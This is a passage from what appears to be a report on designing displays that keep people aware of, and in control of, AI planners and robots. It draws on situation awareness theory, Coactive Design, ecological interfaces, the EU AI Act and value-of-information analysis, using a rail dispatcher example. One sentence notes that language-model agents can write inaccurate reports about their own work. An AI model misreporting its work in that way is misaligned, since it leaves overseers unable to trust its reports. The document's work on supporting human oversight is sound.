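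The wording of a message can hide uncertainty too. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley explains that people judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. Fluent prose can leave these cues out. A dispatcher who reads "track 2 is available" can't tell how old the report is. The wording "track 2 open at 14:03, no later report" would show its age, so the dispatcher would know to check whether the track is still open.

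### SAFE-AI

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) describes SAT as agent-centric because it begins with the agent's attributes. The paper's framework, SAFE-AI, begins with what a particular user needs to know. It also covers systems that make no plans, such as image classifiers. SAFE-AI uses the three levels of SA to sort explanations by the question each one answers.

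Level 1 explanations answer "what" questions about the system's inputs, outputs and decisions. A complex system may have thousands of inputs and outputs, so the designer has to work out which few the user needs.

Level 2 explanations answer "why" questions. People who ask why usually have an alternative in mind, called a foil. A dispatcher who asks "Why track 2?" probably means "Why track 2 and not the siding?" Comparing the delays under the two options would answer that question, whereas listing everything in favour of track 2 would not.

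Level 3 explanations tell the user what the system will do next, or would do if something changed. Sanneman and Shah distinguish two ways of reasoning about changes. In forward simulation, the user makes a change and sees the result, such as the new plan after closing track 2. In backward reasoning, the user starts from a desired result and finds out what would produce it, such as how fast the freight train would have to travel for the AI to choose the siding. Level 3 is separate because knowing the reason for one decision may not let a user predict the next.

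SAFE-AI uses "explanation" broadly, to include an account of what the AI will do next, which is also a central part of display transparency.

Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis for finding out which explanations a user needs. Their example is a hypothetical planetary rover that looks for water. Two people who work with the rover's AI would need different displays. An engineer monitoring the rover's health needs to know how much battery power each possible task would leave. A scientist needs to know which features led the software to classify a rock as it did, and whether different light would change the classification.

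### Problems with the lists

The SA levels give the lists a tidy structure, but researchers do not apply them consistently:

| Information | One placement | Another placement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | Level 1, in SAT | Level 2, in SAFE-AI |
| Its plan | Level 1, in SAT | Level 3 in SAFE-AI if the AI is already carrying it out, otherwise level 1 |
| Its limits | Level 2, in the summary of SAT by Alonso and de la Puente | With projections, in the 2018 version by Chen and colleagues |
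| Uncertainty | Part of level 3, in one experiment with a planning agent | A separate addition to level 3, in the replication |
| Age of the data | Part of the agent's reasoning (level 2), in experiments with a convoy-routing agent | Level 1, in the dispatcher's goal analysis |

Some of these differences have a good explanation. For example, Sanneman and Shah moved goals to level 2 because a goal can be the reason for an action. Other differences are harder to defend. The supply robot's display showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning at level 1 and its top motive at level 2, although the two sound like the same thing. SAT ties uncertainty to projections, but the display marked uncertainty about what the robot had detected around it.

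As in a goal analysis, the label matters less than having the information. The label matters more when designers try to learn from experiments, because "adding level 2" may mean adding different facts in different studies. The National Academies committee found that the information disclosed varied widely between studies. This may be partly why Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten pooled studies that transparency improves performance on average.

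A more basic limitation is that these checklists are too general to settle what a particular display should contain. "Show the agent's reasoning" applies equally to a train planner and a supply robot, and it doesn't specify which reasons to show or in how much detail. A display could include every item on a list and still take more than four minutes to read.

Some critics object instead that the lists cover too little about teamwork. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that both the original SAT model and the committee's requirements consider only the human side of awareness. That is a fair criticism of the 2014 version of SAT, and the paper acknowledges that the 2018 version works in both directions. It is less fair to the committee, which wrote that an AI may also need to model the situation, the shared work, its human teammates and its own performance.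 Quandt (2023) objects that the committee offers no theory of what a human-AI team needs beyond good interaction between a person and an AI. Without one, a designer who reads "division of labour" in the table has little guidance on which parts of it the person must follow from minute to minute.

All the lists assume that someone can supply the information, but this is least certain for information about the AI's limits. An AI trained on data performs worse in situations unlike its training data, and Endsley points out that even its developers may not know which situations those are. She wants developers to find and document such limits, and AI systems to detect when a situation falls outside those limits. The National Academies committee considers it an open research question whether an AI can track its own limitations well enough to improve the handover to a person.

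An AI's reports of its own uncertainty can mislead people. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent can earn more trust by admitting it is unsure, because people learn that it can recognise its limits. That trust would be misplaced when the agent fails to recognise a limit. A planner whose data feed omits some closures cannot flag them, and its confidence may stay high. Language-model agents can also write inaccurate reports about their own work.

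The display can include checks that don't depend on the AI's assessment of itself. It could show the age and source of each input, which the surrounding software can record. A separate program could compare every plan with the dispatcher's own log of closures. Either check would catch this failure even if the AI had no measure of its own limits, though neither would catch every failure.

### Using a checklist with a goal analysis

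A goal analysis can show which items on a checklist are relevant to a person's work. For each decision in the goal tree, the analyst can ask of each checklist item whether a different answer would change what the person does. If it would, the analyst rewrites the item as an information requirement for that decision.

For the dispatcher's question "How far can I trust the AI in a disruption like this one?", the checklist suggests past performance. The dispatcher needs to know how the AI's plans turned out during earlier track closures. An overall success rate would be a poor answer, because most days have no serious disruption. For "What would make me intervene once the plan is running?", the checklist suggests predicted actions, which the analyst can narrow to the next step that would be hard to reverse, such as committing the passenger train to a track.

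The same test also rules out some items. The display can omit the AI's goal if it never changes, because dispatchers can learn it in training. But if a supervisor can switch the goal from punctuality to keeping announced platforms, dispatchers need to see the current setting. The AI's estimate of the dispatcher's workload matters only if the AI changes its behaviour because of it.

The goal analysis also produces requirements that are not on any of the lists, such as the deadline for using the siding. That deadline depends on an option the AI did not propose, so it is not part of the AI's state, its plan or the projected results of that plan.

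## Deriving requirements from shared tasks, physical constraints and published standards

The siding deadline came from an analysis of one dispatcher's goals. Designers can also start from the tasks that a person and a machine share, the physical limits of the system they control, or requirements that others have already written. These starting points reveal some requirements that interviews about goals tend to miss.

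### Coactive Design

Coactive Design is a method for building robots that work closely with people. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, begin with interdependence, meaning the relationships that team members use to make up for something one of them lacks, or to do a job better together. Some help is necessary, as when a robot that cannot recognise a hose needs someone to point it out. Other help is optional, like a colleague's remark that it has started to rain. The method covers both, and each relationship can create three kinds of requirement:

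- Observability: each member can see what matters about the other's state and knowledge.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Observability and predictability together mean nearly the same thing as display transparency. Directability adds a need for controls, since knowing that a plan is wrong helps little if the person cannot change it.

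To find the relationships, the designer breaks the job into subtasks and notes the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. The designer then rates every team member on every subtask, once as the performer and once as a helper. A performer may be reliable, unreliable, only partly able or unable. A helper may be indispensable, make the result more reliable, save time or be unable to help.

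A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where several of the authors worked, used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge. The US defence research agency DARPA held this contest in 2013, and teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow network. One task began with picking up a hose. The team's ratings for that step included the following, in simplified form:

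| Subtask | Robot as performer | Operator as helper | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each footstep | Must manage alone | Can offer little, because of a half-second network delay | Reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Unable | Indispensable | The operator sees the hose and can tell the robot where it is |
| Position the hand | Unreliable | Makes it more reliable | The operator sees what the arm can reach and can correct it |
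| Check the grip | Unable | Indispensable | The operator can view the hand and hose from any side |

The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the video image to tell the robot where the real hose was. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. A virtual arm turned red when the real arm could not reach the chosen position. The operator used this virtual arm for 99% of arm commands in the five hose runs and controlled individual joints for the other 1%. Three of the runs would have failed without that 1%, so rare use alone was not a good reason to remove the joint controls.

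The team also tried recording a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. The replay kept failing, partly because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. Previewing each step made the robot more transparent but did not solve the problem, because an operator who saw a bad step could only abort. The preview became useful only once the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the contest's hose runs, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention and 8 failed, and the team recovered from all 8.

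In a table for the rail dispatcher, the revealing subtask would be checking a plan against current closures. The AI is unreliable at this because its data feed omits some closures, and the dispatcher can help. To do so, the dispatcher needs to see which closures the plan allowed for, know whether the AI will wait for an answer, and have a way to add a missing closure and get a new plan. Swapping the roles produces further requirements. If the dispatcher re-plans by hand, the AI could check the new plan for conflicts, but only if it receives it.

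The table depends on the designers' ratings. If the designers do not know that the feed omits some closures, they will rate the AI as reliable, and the table will not show that the dispatcher has to check. The method also starts from an ordinary task analysis, so the table will lack any subtask that the analysis missed, such as noticing a crew on the wrong track.

A requirement can be too weak even when the table row it comes from is accurate. Johnson and colleagues rework an example from the roboticist Terrence Fong, whose robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. From the table they conclude that a person must see the obstacle, that the robot must ask before going on, and that the answer must change what the robot does. Fong's handheld display showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question, which they consider clearly sufficient. The Waymo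 car in Austin also asked a yes-or-no question, and answering "No" let it drive past a school bus. The requirements for Fong's robot do not include telling the person what it will do after each answer.

IHMC won the contest with 52 of 60 possible points, against 39 for the runner-up, in a field of 26 teams. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, which is slight evidence against the idea that IHMC simply had better walking software. But the teams also differed in their programmers, operators and much else, so the result is weak evidence for the method. A 2022 review of experiments published up to January 2021 found none that tested the coactive model. Johnson and colleagues cite their own 2012 experiment, but they describe it as showing that design choices can affect performance, which does not establish that their method leads to good choices.

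### Cognitive Work Analysis and Ecological Interface Design

Goal trees and task tables mostly describe work that somebody has anticipated. Cognitive Work Analysis, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed for complex systems such as nuclear plants, starts from what the system makes possible and impossible. These limits still hold in situations that nobody foresaw. Later stages of the analysis cover tasks, strategies, the division of work and the skills people need, but display designers rely most on the first stage, a model called the abstraction hierarchy. It usually has five levels, which might look like this for the dispatcher's stretch of railway:

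| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Move trains safely and on time |
| Laws and priorities | Two trains cannot occupy the same section at once; a moving train needs a certain distance to stop; delay should be small |
| General functions | Running, overtaking, protecting crews |
| Equipment and what it can do | Tracks 1 and 2, the crossover, the siding, the freight train at its reduced speed |
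| Physical form and location | The length of the siding, the position of the broken rail |

The level above an entry gives the reason for it, and the level below gives the means. The passenger train has to overtake the freight train, and the equipment for doing so is either track 2 or the siding. Once the rail on track 2 breaks, only the siding remains. The analyst finds that option in the model of the railway, even if neither the experts nor the AI suggest it.

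Ecological Interface Design (EID), which Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed around 1990, puts the limits themselves on the screen. For railways, designers could use a time-distance graph, which shows each train as a line with time on one axis and position on the other. If the dispatcher's graph for track 2 shades the closed section from 14:06 onward, the AI's plan appears as a line that runs into the shaded area, and the dispatcher can reject it without knowing anything about the AI's reasoning or data feed. A similar graph for track 1 could show the last moment at which the freight train can still reach the siding in time. Both graphs would still work if a flood slowed every train to walking pace, even if the railway had no procedure for that and the AI had no training data on it.

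The graph depends on an accurate record of the limits. If nobody had reported the broken rail, it would have shown track 2 as open. The hierarchy also describes only the railway and not the AI, so it doesn't show what the AI will do at 14:25 if nobody has answered. This approach suits physical limits best. EID also covers limits that people set, such as rules and priorities, but a dispatcher may sometimes have good reason to change an announced platform, so a display that drew it in the same way as a broken rail would be misleading.

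EID has better experimental support than the other routes described here. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) compared ecological displays with traditional and user-centred ones, using licensed operators in a plant simulator. The ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that went beyond the plant's procedures, which is where the theory predicts a benefit.

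A second experiment is closer to the dispatcher's problem. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, asked sixteen people to monitor a sometimes faulty automated system that gave advice on keeping aircraft apart. Making the links between the aircraft and the limits explicit on the display helped participants detect and diagnose faults in a complex traffic scenario. It also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation whether or not there was a fault. Such a display may therefore reduce over-reliance but cause some under-reliance.

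EID is less helpful for deciding when a person needs which information. Mussi and colleagues propose combining it with the Joint Control Framework, which places the activities of people and machines, such as perceiving, deciding and acting, on one timeline. The framework also assigns each activity to one of six levels of abstraction, from the status of individual assets (level 1) to the overall situation (level 6). A plan belongs to level 3, and someone who receives one may also need to know the practical constraints on carrying it out (level 2), the trade-offs (level 4) or the goals (level 5).

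At 14:14 the dispatcher receives a plan. The display should show the practical constraints first, because the closure of track 2 already rules the plan out. The dispatcher needs the trade-offs only when comparing the remaining options, and all of this has to happen by 14:18. EID would supply the display's content and form, and the Joint Control Framework would supply its timing. Mussi and colleagues argue that the two fit together because both start from the limits of the work environment and only later consider who does what. Their work is a research proposal, and they acknowledge that no general "cookbook" for designing human-automation interaction exists yet.

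### The MITRE guide

Designers can also take requirements from published guidance. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, found that organisations buying military systems were not systematically applying research on automation. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance* describes how MITRE staff and a colleague at the Air Force Research Laboratory rewrote the research findings as requirements, hoping that developers would be more likely to use them. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups the results under ten themes. Observability, predictability and directability appear again, along with directing attention, exploring possible solutions, adaptability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation and the design process.

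Two of the general requirements apply directly to the fault in the dispatcher's plan. The system should tell the user what information it did not consider when producing a solution, and it should show when information was last updated. The planner could not meet the first requirement for a closure it had received no data about. The guide calls its requirements evidence-based and cites research for most of them, but not for showing when information was last updated.

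The requirements are meant to suit anything from a vehicle to a digital assistant, and some contradict each other, so McDermott and colleagues expect designers to adapt them through interviews. They recommend at least three to five experts for each role and about 90 minutes per interview. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned AI and asks about the expert's hardest tasks, present automation and a difficult incident. The remaining hour goes to questions linked to the themes, such as these:

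- What should the automation tell you while it is working for you?
- When were you confused about what your system was doing?
- What would concern you most if a new person took over your job?

The question about a new colleague is a clever way to avoid a weakness of goal interviews, because even dispatchers who have never used an AI planner know which parts of the job a newcomer gets wrong. Describing the planned AI at the start should also help, but it may not be enough, because people can still misjudge an AI's limits after a short description.

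The analyst then labels each statement in the notes with up to three themes and turns the statements into requirements. The analyst can start from the guide and make a general requirement specific. For an automated telescope, the ability to redirect the system's tasks might become the ability to intervene when it starts to close the dome. The analyst can also start from what people said. Army planners' comments led to a request for a history of updates showing who made each change and when other users received it. A similar record of track closures would show the dispatcher whether the AI had received them.

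McDermott and colleagues also turned the themes into a questionnaire for evaluating existing systems and tried it in July 2017 on a prototype for commanding unmanned vehicles. Answers became shorter and less useful as the questions went on, so McDermott and colleagues now recommend asking them in an interview. The trial still revealed, for example, that plans the system had started by itself appeared on the screen and users had to investigate why. This does not show that people perform better once designers have fixed such faults. The literature search behind the guide dates from 2016 and 2017, so its requirements predate language-model agents.

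### A taxonomy of published requirements

With so many published requirements to draw on, designers may not notice what their own specification leaves out. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, provide a scheme for checking. The researchers, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester, collected 361 requirements from 14 sources, among them NASA and international standards and MITRE's requirements. They sorted these into 6 categories and 21 subcategories, then tried the scheme on 448 further requirements from 19 other sources. The dispatcher examples in this table are invented:

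| Category | Of the first 361 | Of the further 448 | Example for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | 70 | Show whether the AI is planning or already setting routes |
| Control and coordination | 59 | 62 | Show who is responsible for entering closures |
| Communication and decision support | 100 | 131 | Give the reason for choosing track 2 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | 60 | Let the dispatcher override the AI |
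| Team performance monitoring | 9 | 21 | Detect that the dispatcher is overloaded |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | 104 | Give dispatchers an adequate understanding of how the planner works |

Of the further 448 requirements, 412 fitted a subcategory. The other 36 fitted only a category, and the researchers treat them as candidates for new subcategories. The scheme is therefore broad enough to include most published requirements for human-robot teams. But the test compares published requirements only with each other, so a specification that covered every subcategory could still omit something users need.

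The subcategories with few entries are the most useful to a display designer. Only 3 of the first 361 requirements concerned telling users that a problem is beyond a decision aid's abilities, and none of the further 448 did. Mavridou and colleagues interpret this, along with the low counts for restarting a system, overriding it and recovering from failure, as a real gap in current specifications. The counts support that interpretation for decision aids but are less convincing for recovery from failure. That subcategory had 11 entries in the first collection and 1 in the second, so its count seems to depend heavily on the choice of sources. Counts are also a poor measure of importance, since a system may need only one good requirement for an override.

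Situation awareness has no category of its own in the taxonomy because Mavridou and colleagues regard it as an outcome that many kinds of requirement support. They acknowledge that the taxonomy does not fully represent projection, particularly anticipating when control will pass between person and machine. The dispatcher's deadline for using the siding is also a projection, and a designer who relied only on the taxonomy could easily overlook it.

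### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some display requirements compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must contain much of the information the article specifies, including the system's known limits. Article 14 requires suitable interface tools so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is running. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine. In this report's terms, the instructions for use mainly build a mental model, while Article 14 is closer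 to situation awareness.

Neither article applied yet in early December 2026. An amending law that came into force in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The dates are fixed, and most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Robots that count as machinery will come under the machinery regulation instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* obliges the Commission to add the same requirements to that regulation.

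The AI Act's articles on high-risk systems may not cover the dispatcher's planner. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives transport as an example of high-risk infrastructure, but the list in the 2024 text includes road traffic and not railways. Even where the articles apply, they set outcomes and leave the display to the designer. For example, a duty to let people notice anomalies does not require a display to show the age of the data behind a plan. Harmonised technical standards should supply such detail, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for the postponement.

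### The same fault by different routes

The fault in the 14:14 plan, which sends a train over a track that closed at 14:06, shows how the routes differ:

| Route | What it would probably add to the display | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed task analysis | Whether the plan allows for every closure | What the AI needs to know about the dispatcher's own plans |
| Coactive Design | A way to enter the missing closure and get a new plan | The need to check, if designers think the AI receives every closure |
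| Ecological Interface Design | The closed track, drawn across the planned route | What the AI will do if nobody answers |
| MITRE guide | The age of the data and a record of who received the closure | The siding deadline, unless an interview brings it up |
| 2026 taxonomy | A warning when a situation is beyond the AI's abilities | The siding deadline |
| EU AI Act | A way to reject the plan and stop the AI | Which facts would justify rejecting it |

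The best main route depends on the work. EID is strongest where firm physical limits govern the job and unforeseen situations are dangerous, as in a power plant or on a railway. It is less useful to someone who supervises an AI that drafts contracts, because few physical limits apply. Coactive Design suits teams in which the person and the machine both act and can take over from each other. The catalogues take little effort to use but, like the checklists of what an AI should disclose, are too general to use alone. They are best used late, to check requirements the designer has derived another way.

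## Choosing which information to show, and when

The analysis of a job produces more information requirements than a screen can show or a person can take in. Designers can use decision theory to judge each item by how much it would improve people's decisions. This is a better test than how often people use an item, which would exclude information that matters only in an emergency.

### The value of information

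A signal is anything the display might show. The value of its information is the expected payoff of the best action with the signal, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it. This definition assumes an ideal user who knows how reliable the signal is and draws the right conclusion from it. For such a user, the value is never negative, because they can always ignore the signal, and it is zero if the signal would never change what they do.

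Suppose that 10% of the plans an AI gives a rail dispatcher are wrong. Accepting a wrong plan delays trains by 100 minutes. Checking a plan finds every error but delays trains by 8 minutes, because they wait while the dispatcher checks. (These figures are invented.) Accepting every plan would cause an average delay of 10 minutes per plan, and checking every plan would cause 8, so without further information the dispatcher should always check.

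Now the designer considers adding a warning flag, which a separate program puts on any plan that seems to conflict with the log of track closures. It flags 80% of wrong plans and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 plans:

- It flags 80 of the 100 wrong plans and 90 of the 900 right ones, so a flagged plan has a 47% chance of being wrong.
- It leaves 830 plans unflagged, of which 20 are wrong, or 2.4%.

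A check costs 8 and a missed error costs 100, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 8%. The dispatcher should therefore check the flagged plans and accept the others. The 170 checks cost 1,360 and the 20 missed errors cost 2,000, or 3.36 per plan across all 1,000 plans. The flag is worth 8 − 3.36 = 4.64 per plan, less the cost of reading it.

How long a display takes to read depends partly on its format. The National Academies committee cites a 1994 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which the way a system showed its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide.

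A weaker flag could be useless, even if it gave some information about the plan, because it would not change the dispatcher's decision. If it caught only 20% of wrong plans and still flagged 10% of right ones, an unflagged plan would have a 9% chance of being wrong, so the dispatcher should check every plan, flagged or not.

The flag's value also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a wrong plan costs. If only 1% of the AI's plans were wrong, a plan flagged by the original, stronger program would have only a 7.5% chance of being wrong. The dispatcher should then accept even flagged plans, so the flag would be worthless. But if a wrong plan cost 1,000 instead of 100, the flag would be worth 5.14 per plan at the same error rate. An item that rarely matters can therefore belong on the display if the errors it prevents are costly enough.

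An item's value depends on what else the display shows, so designers cannot just rank items by their separate values and keep the top ten. A second flag that marked exactly the same plans as the first would be worth 4.64 if shown alone, but would add nothing to a display that already included the first. Other items are useful only together. To see the fault in the 14:14 plan, the dispatcher needs to know both the plan's route and that track 2 is closed. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) accounts for this with the Shapley value, which averages what an item adds across all the combinations it could appear in. That calculation covers only signals that somebody has recorded. A simpler precaution is to compare whole candidate displays for one decision.

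### When people misread a signal

Real users may do worse than the ideal one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the value of information as an upper bound on the benefit, because people may misinterpret an AI's signal or give it too much or too little weight. With the original flag, the dispatcher's results could vary widely:

| What the dispatcher does | Cost per plan | Compared with having no flag |
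|---|---|---|
| Checks flagged plans and accepts the rest | 3.36 | Saves 4.64 |
| Dismisses half the flags as false alarms and accepts the rest of the plans unchecked | 6.68 | Saves 1.32 |
| Ignores the flag and checks everything | 8.00 | No change |
| Dismisses every flag and accepts everything | 10.00 | Loses 2.00 |
| Takes the flag to mean "approved", so accepts flagged plans and checks the rest | 14.64 | Loses 6.64 |

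Dismissing flags is tempting because 90 of the 170 are false alarms. A dispatcher who dismisses more than about 70% of the flags does worse than with no flags, because having flags has also led them to stop checking unflagged plans.

A dispatcher can also follow the flag correctly but overestimate how many wrong plans it catches. Suppose that in an unusual disruption the flag catches only 20% of wrong plans, and the dispatcher still accepts every unflagged plan. The cost rises to 8.88 per plan. An ideal user would have known to keep checking every plan, at a cost of 8 each.

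Experiments confirm that information that should help users may not. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked people to choose uninhabited vehicles for missions with the help of automated advice. Showing more of the reasoning behind the advice made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Showing the automation's confidence did not, although confidence might seem a more direct clue to when the advice is wrong. So although designers can use a calculation to eliminate items that would be useless even to an ideal user, they have to test the rest on real users.

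### What the person already knows

Some information is relevant to a decision but would not improve it, because the person already takes it into account. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a signal adds to the information already reflected in people's decisions. If *R* is the best expected payoff from a set of information, *D* the person's own decisions and *V* the new signal, then:

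added value = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

The reasoning is that if people use a piece of information, their decisions must eventually vary with it. A low result means either that the signal is irrelevant or that people already use it. The dispatcher closed track 2 personally, so a message that it is closed adds little, while showing whether the AI's plan allows for the closure adds much more.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people recruited online, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers labeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two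 were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By their measure, the first model could add more than twice as much to people's own guesses.

It helped people slightly more. Averaged over three versions of the display, it cut their error by 6.24 percentage points, against 5.96 for the second model, and the 95% intervals for the two figures overlapped. The version of the display made a bigger difference. With the first model, the reductions were:

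- 5.96 points with the prediction alone
- 5.88 points with a standard explanation, which listed how far each feature had raised or lowered the predicted price
- 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the features through which the AI added most to what people already knew

The standard explanation was no better than none, so the benefit came from pointing people to what they were missing. With the second model, the highlighted version cut error by only 5.31 points, less than that model's average. Highlighting seems to help only when the AI has something to add. Guo and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept because they built the AI's advantage into the task.

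They also analysed judgements that 5,524 people had made in an earlier study of deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their judgements reached only about 30%, so they failed to use most of the information in those predictions. The analysis also found that people could gain more than the AI from attending to flickering faces, so a display for this task might point out flicker.

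The method requires records of what people saw, what they decided and what turned out to be right. Designers rarely have these for a display that does not exist yet, and serious rail disruptions are too rare to provide many. Simulator sessions could provide some, and rough estimates are often enough. In the dispatcher's case, the flag would still be worth 2.92 per plan if the AI's error rate were 5% instead of 10%. The designer can vary each estimate like this to see which ones affect the choice.

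### How much detail to show

Once an item has earned its place, the designer still has to decide how finely to present it. A plan that affects 40 trains could come with 40 delays to the nearest minute, or with three groups: on time, slightly late and very late. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, apply a mathematical account of this choice, the information bottleneck. It looks for the summary *Z* of some detailed data *X* that best predicts a quantity *Y*, while keeping as little of *X* as possible:

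maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *Z*)

Here *I* is the number of bits of information that one variable carries about another. The first term measures how informative the summary is, and the second measures how complex it is. A larger *β* penalises complexity more and produces coarser groups. In practice, Sanneman and colleagues replaced the first term with distortion, the average squared error in predicting *Y* from the summary.

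They then tested whether these quantities match what people experience. In one version of the experiment, 51 participants had to work out how an AI valued the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, using a heat map that grouped the squares into between one and eight regions. In one grid, values fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other they were random. Some maps grouped squares by value, but others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column, so a map could be as complex as a good one and still convey little about the values. Participants ranked features by their value to the AI, drew the best route across the grid and rated their workload.

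People understood less as distortion rose. The correlation between distortion and correct ranking was −0.83 for the random grid and −0.97 for the regular grid. For the routes, it was −0.68 and −0.63. Workload rose with complexity in the random grid (0.53), but the correlation in the regular grid was weak and not statistically significant (0.23).

A second version, in which 47 people learned the values of colours, gave weaker results. Distortion was still associated with poorer ranking (−0.47 and −0.40), but not reliably with worse routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons: people could sometimes find the best route by luck, and the heat map was separate from the grid where they drew their routes, so they had to translate between the two. If the second reason is right, a good summary can fail because of where it appears on the screen.

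Sanneman and colleagues propose that the designer set the highest acceptable workload, find the corresponding complexity, and then minimise distortion at that complexity. This would rule out grouping the 40 trains by operating company when the dispatcher needs to know which trains the plan delays. Three company groups take about as much effort to read as three delay groups but reveal much less about the delays.

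The rule is hard to apply exactly in practice, because the researchers knew the true values they were summarising, used small problems, and set no time limit. Distortion also counts errors of the same size equally, wherever they occur. The dispatcher needs precise figures near a deadline, where two minutes can change the decision, but rough figures are enough elsewhere. The value of information accounts for this difference.

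### During the work, or before and after it

The effort of reading an item depends on when it appears. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley favours showing information about the AI in real time, because people struggle to keep an accurate mental model of an AI that learns.

Christopher Miller would move much of the information an AI shows during live work to training, planning and debriefing, which he calls "displaced transparency". Following live information takes up attention that automation was supposed to free. In some settings, such as deep space or a battlefield with jammed radios, the information may not arrive at all.

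In one of his examples, a supervisor and an autonomous aircraft agree on a reconnaissance mission. The aircraft will spend an hour flying to the search area and an hour searching it. It will then watch any target it has found, or head for the exit point if it has found none. After 45 minutes the supervisor knows, without any message, roughly where the aircraft is, why it is going there and what it will do next. If the aircraft later reports that it is watching something, the supervisor can infer that it found a target. Because they share a plan, the aircraft may need to report only departures from it.

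Miller also cites a meta-analysis of 46 samples in which debriefing improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. This result supports debriefing in general but does not show that it can replace a live display of what an AI is doing.

Miller accepts that a plan can go wrong and that a supervisor who is told nothing will not know. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how much a person can learn in advance and how much attention they can spare while working. A briefing could have explained to the dispatcher that the planner minimises total delay and that its data feed omits some closures, but it could not have covered a rail that broke during the shift. By the measure that Guo and colleagues use, a good briefing lowers the value of showing the same facts live, because the dispatcher already acts on them. That value rises again if an update changes the planner and nobody revises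 the briefing. The National Academies committee says that more knowledge is needed about which information is most valuable in real time.

*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) takes a middle position in its design for a system that defends against small drones. Operators would learn the system's purpose in training, review its approach to the coming task in a briefing, and go over its behaviour afterwards. During the task, the display could list the actions currently allowed against each drone, the rule that permits each one, and any change expected as the drone moves. The existing system gives no reason when an action is unavailable, and it can confuse operators by acting on its own. Barber and colleagues expect people to need less live information as they gain experience. The paper describes a plan to test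 this but reports no results.

The display could also adjust to the person's state. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) models a user's sense of control as a quantity that drifts downward when information exceeds a certain level. In the paper's simulations, the best policy gives information while the user has capacity to spare and withholds it once that capacity runs low. But the model assumes that too much information lowers the quality of decisions, so the simulations don't show whether this is true of people. The model also treats information as a single amount, so a display that followed it literally could hide the closure warning during a disruption, when the dispatcher is busiest and most needs it. It would be safer to hide the low-value items and keep the warning.

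### Continuous, sequential or on-demand display

A live display can show an item all the time, present items in a fixed order, or wait for the user to ask. In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who stepped through all of it in order, were about as accurate, and trusted the system more. They asked for the detailed information on 68% of trials.

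Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested whether people would use automated advice more accurately if they could choose how much detail to see. They reasoned that people who ask for information are more likely to study it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, each participant completed 150 missions, choosing one of two uninhabited vehicles for each. The automation recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

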